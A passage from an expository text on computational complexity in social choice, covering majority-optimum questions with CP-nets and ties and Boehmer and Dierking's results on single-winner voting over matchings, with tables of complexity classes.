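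Ruling out incomparable outcomes and ties is also enough. With complete rankings, "no" answers have certificates too, so majority dominance is in both NP and co-NP even if the test is slow. An outcome that α fails to beat, together with the voters' certificates, proves that α is not the optimum. The argument with 40 challengers still applies, so the existence question is in both Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ.

| Preference test | Voters' relations | Is α the majority optimum? | Is there one? |
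|---|---|---|---|
| in P | any strict orders | in co-NP | in S₂ᴾ |
| in NP | rankings only | in co-NP | in Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ |
| in NP | any strict orders | Π₂ᴾ-complete for CP-nets | Π₂ᴾ-hard for CP-nets, in D₂ᴾ |

The hardness thus needs both a slow test and unranked pairs. Neither Gilboa's tolerance for indifferent voters nor the stricter count for CP-nets explains the gap. Using the tolerant count with CP-nets would make comparisons harder. With two voters, if one prefers α, then α beats β as long as the other does not prefer β, and for CP-nets there may be no short proof that the other voter lacks that preference.

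A fast test of whether one outcome beats another makes little difference when an outcome need only be optimal, meaning that for every rival, the rival does not beat it. Gilboa and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether some division into groups is beaten by no other is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, although comparing two divisions is easy. This matches the result for CP-nets. With a slow test, the condition for optimality becomes "for every rival and every set of certificates", which is still a single "for every". The optimum must beat every rival, so a slow test adds a "there is" after the "for every".

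Ties can make a question hard even when any two outcomes can be compared quickly. Suppose there are two voters and we want an outcome such that every other outcome is worse for at least one of them. Without ties, the first voter's favourite always qualifies. If ties are allowed, every outcome may have another that is equally good for both voters, so there may be no such outcome. Gilboa and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

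### Voting on matchings

The forward sweep assumes that every combination of values is available. In many group decisions, most combinations are impossible, and the possible outcomes are given only implicitly. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, 2026) considers a company whose managers must jointly assign applicants to internships. Each possible assignment is a matching, a set of applicant–position pairs in which no applicant or position appears twice. With ten applicants, each eligible for all ten positions, there are 234,662,231 matchings, including those that leave some positions empty.

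Each voter names a favourite matching, which takes about 40 bits in this example. A utility rule then extends this to all other matchings:

- Under the overlap rule, utility rises by a fixed amount for every pair that a matching shares with the favourite.
- Under the one-pair rule, a voter approves any matching that shares at least one pair with the favourite.
- Under the κ-missing rule, a voter approves any matching that lacks at most κ pairs of the favourite.

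All three make it easy to compare two matchings, but most questions about the group are still hard.

| Question | Overlap | One pair | κ-missing, κ ≥ 2 | κ-missing, κ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can total utility reach a given level? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Can everyone's utility reach a given level? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Is a matching one that no other improves on for everyone? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | P |
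| Is a matching a Condorcet winner? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a Condorcet winner? | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Under the overlap rule, maximising the voters' total utility takes polynomial time. Each pair contributes separately to the total, adding the utility of all the voters whose favourites contain it, so standard algorithms for maximum-weight matching find the best outcome. Deciding whether some matching gives every voter at least a given utility is NP-complete under the same rule.

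The change from κ = 1 to κ = 2 parallels the change from two-literal to three-literal clauses in satisfiability problems. A matching lacks at most one pair of a favourite exactly when it contains at least one of every two pairs in the favourite. Each such condition is a two-literal clause, and so is each condition that two pairs with a common applicant or position cannot both occur. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve formulas made up of two-literal clauses. With κ = 2, the conditions on favourites concern three pairs at a time, and satisfiability with three-literal clauses is NP-complete.

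Under the two approval rules, a matching that loses to no other always exists, because a matching with the most approvals cannot lose. Finding one is hard, however, because any such matching must have the most approvals, and finding the highest number of approvals is NP-hard.

Boehmer and Dierking show that deciding whether some matching is a Condorcet winner is NP-hard. The work on circuits gives an upper bound, because a small circuit can compute a voter's utility for a matching and give every invalid set of pairs a lower value than any matching. The problem is therefore in PCW, and so in S₂ᴾ.

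Boehmer and Dierking also considered allowing only maximal matchings, those to which no further pair can be added. Under the κ-missing rule, the number of candidates that matter is then polynomial for each fixed κ, and all the questions have polynomial-time algorithms. Under the other two rules, only one hard question becomes easy. With the one-pair rule, it becomes trivial to check that no other matching is better for everyone.
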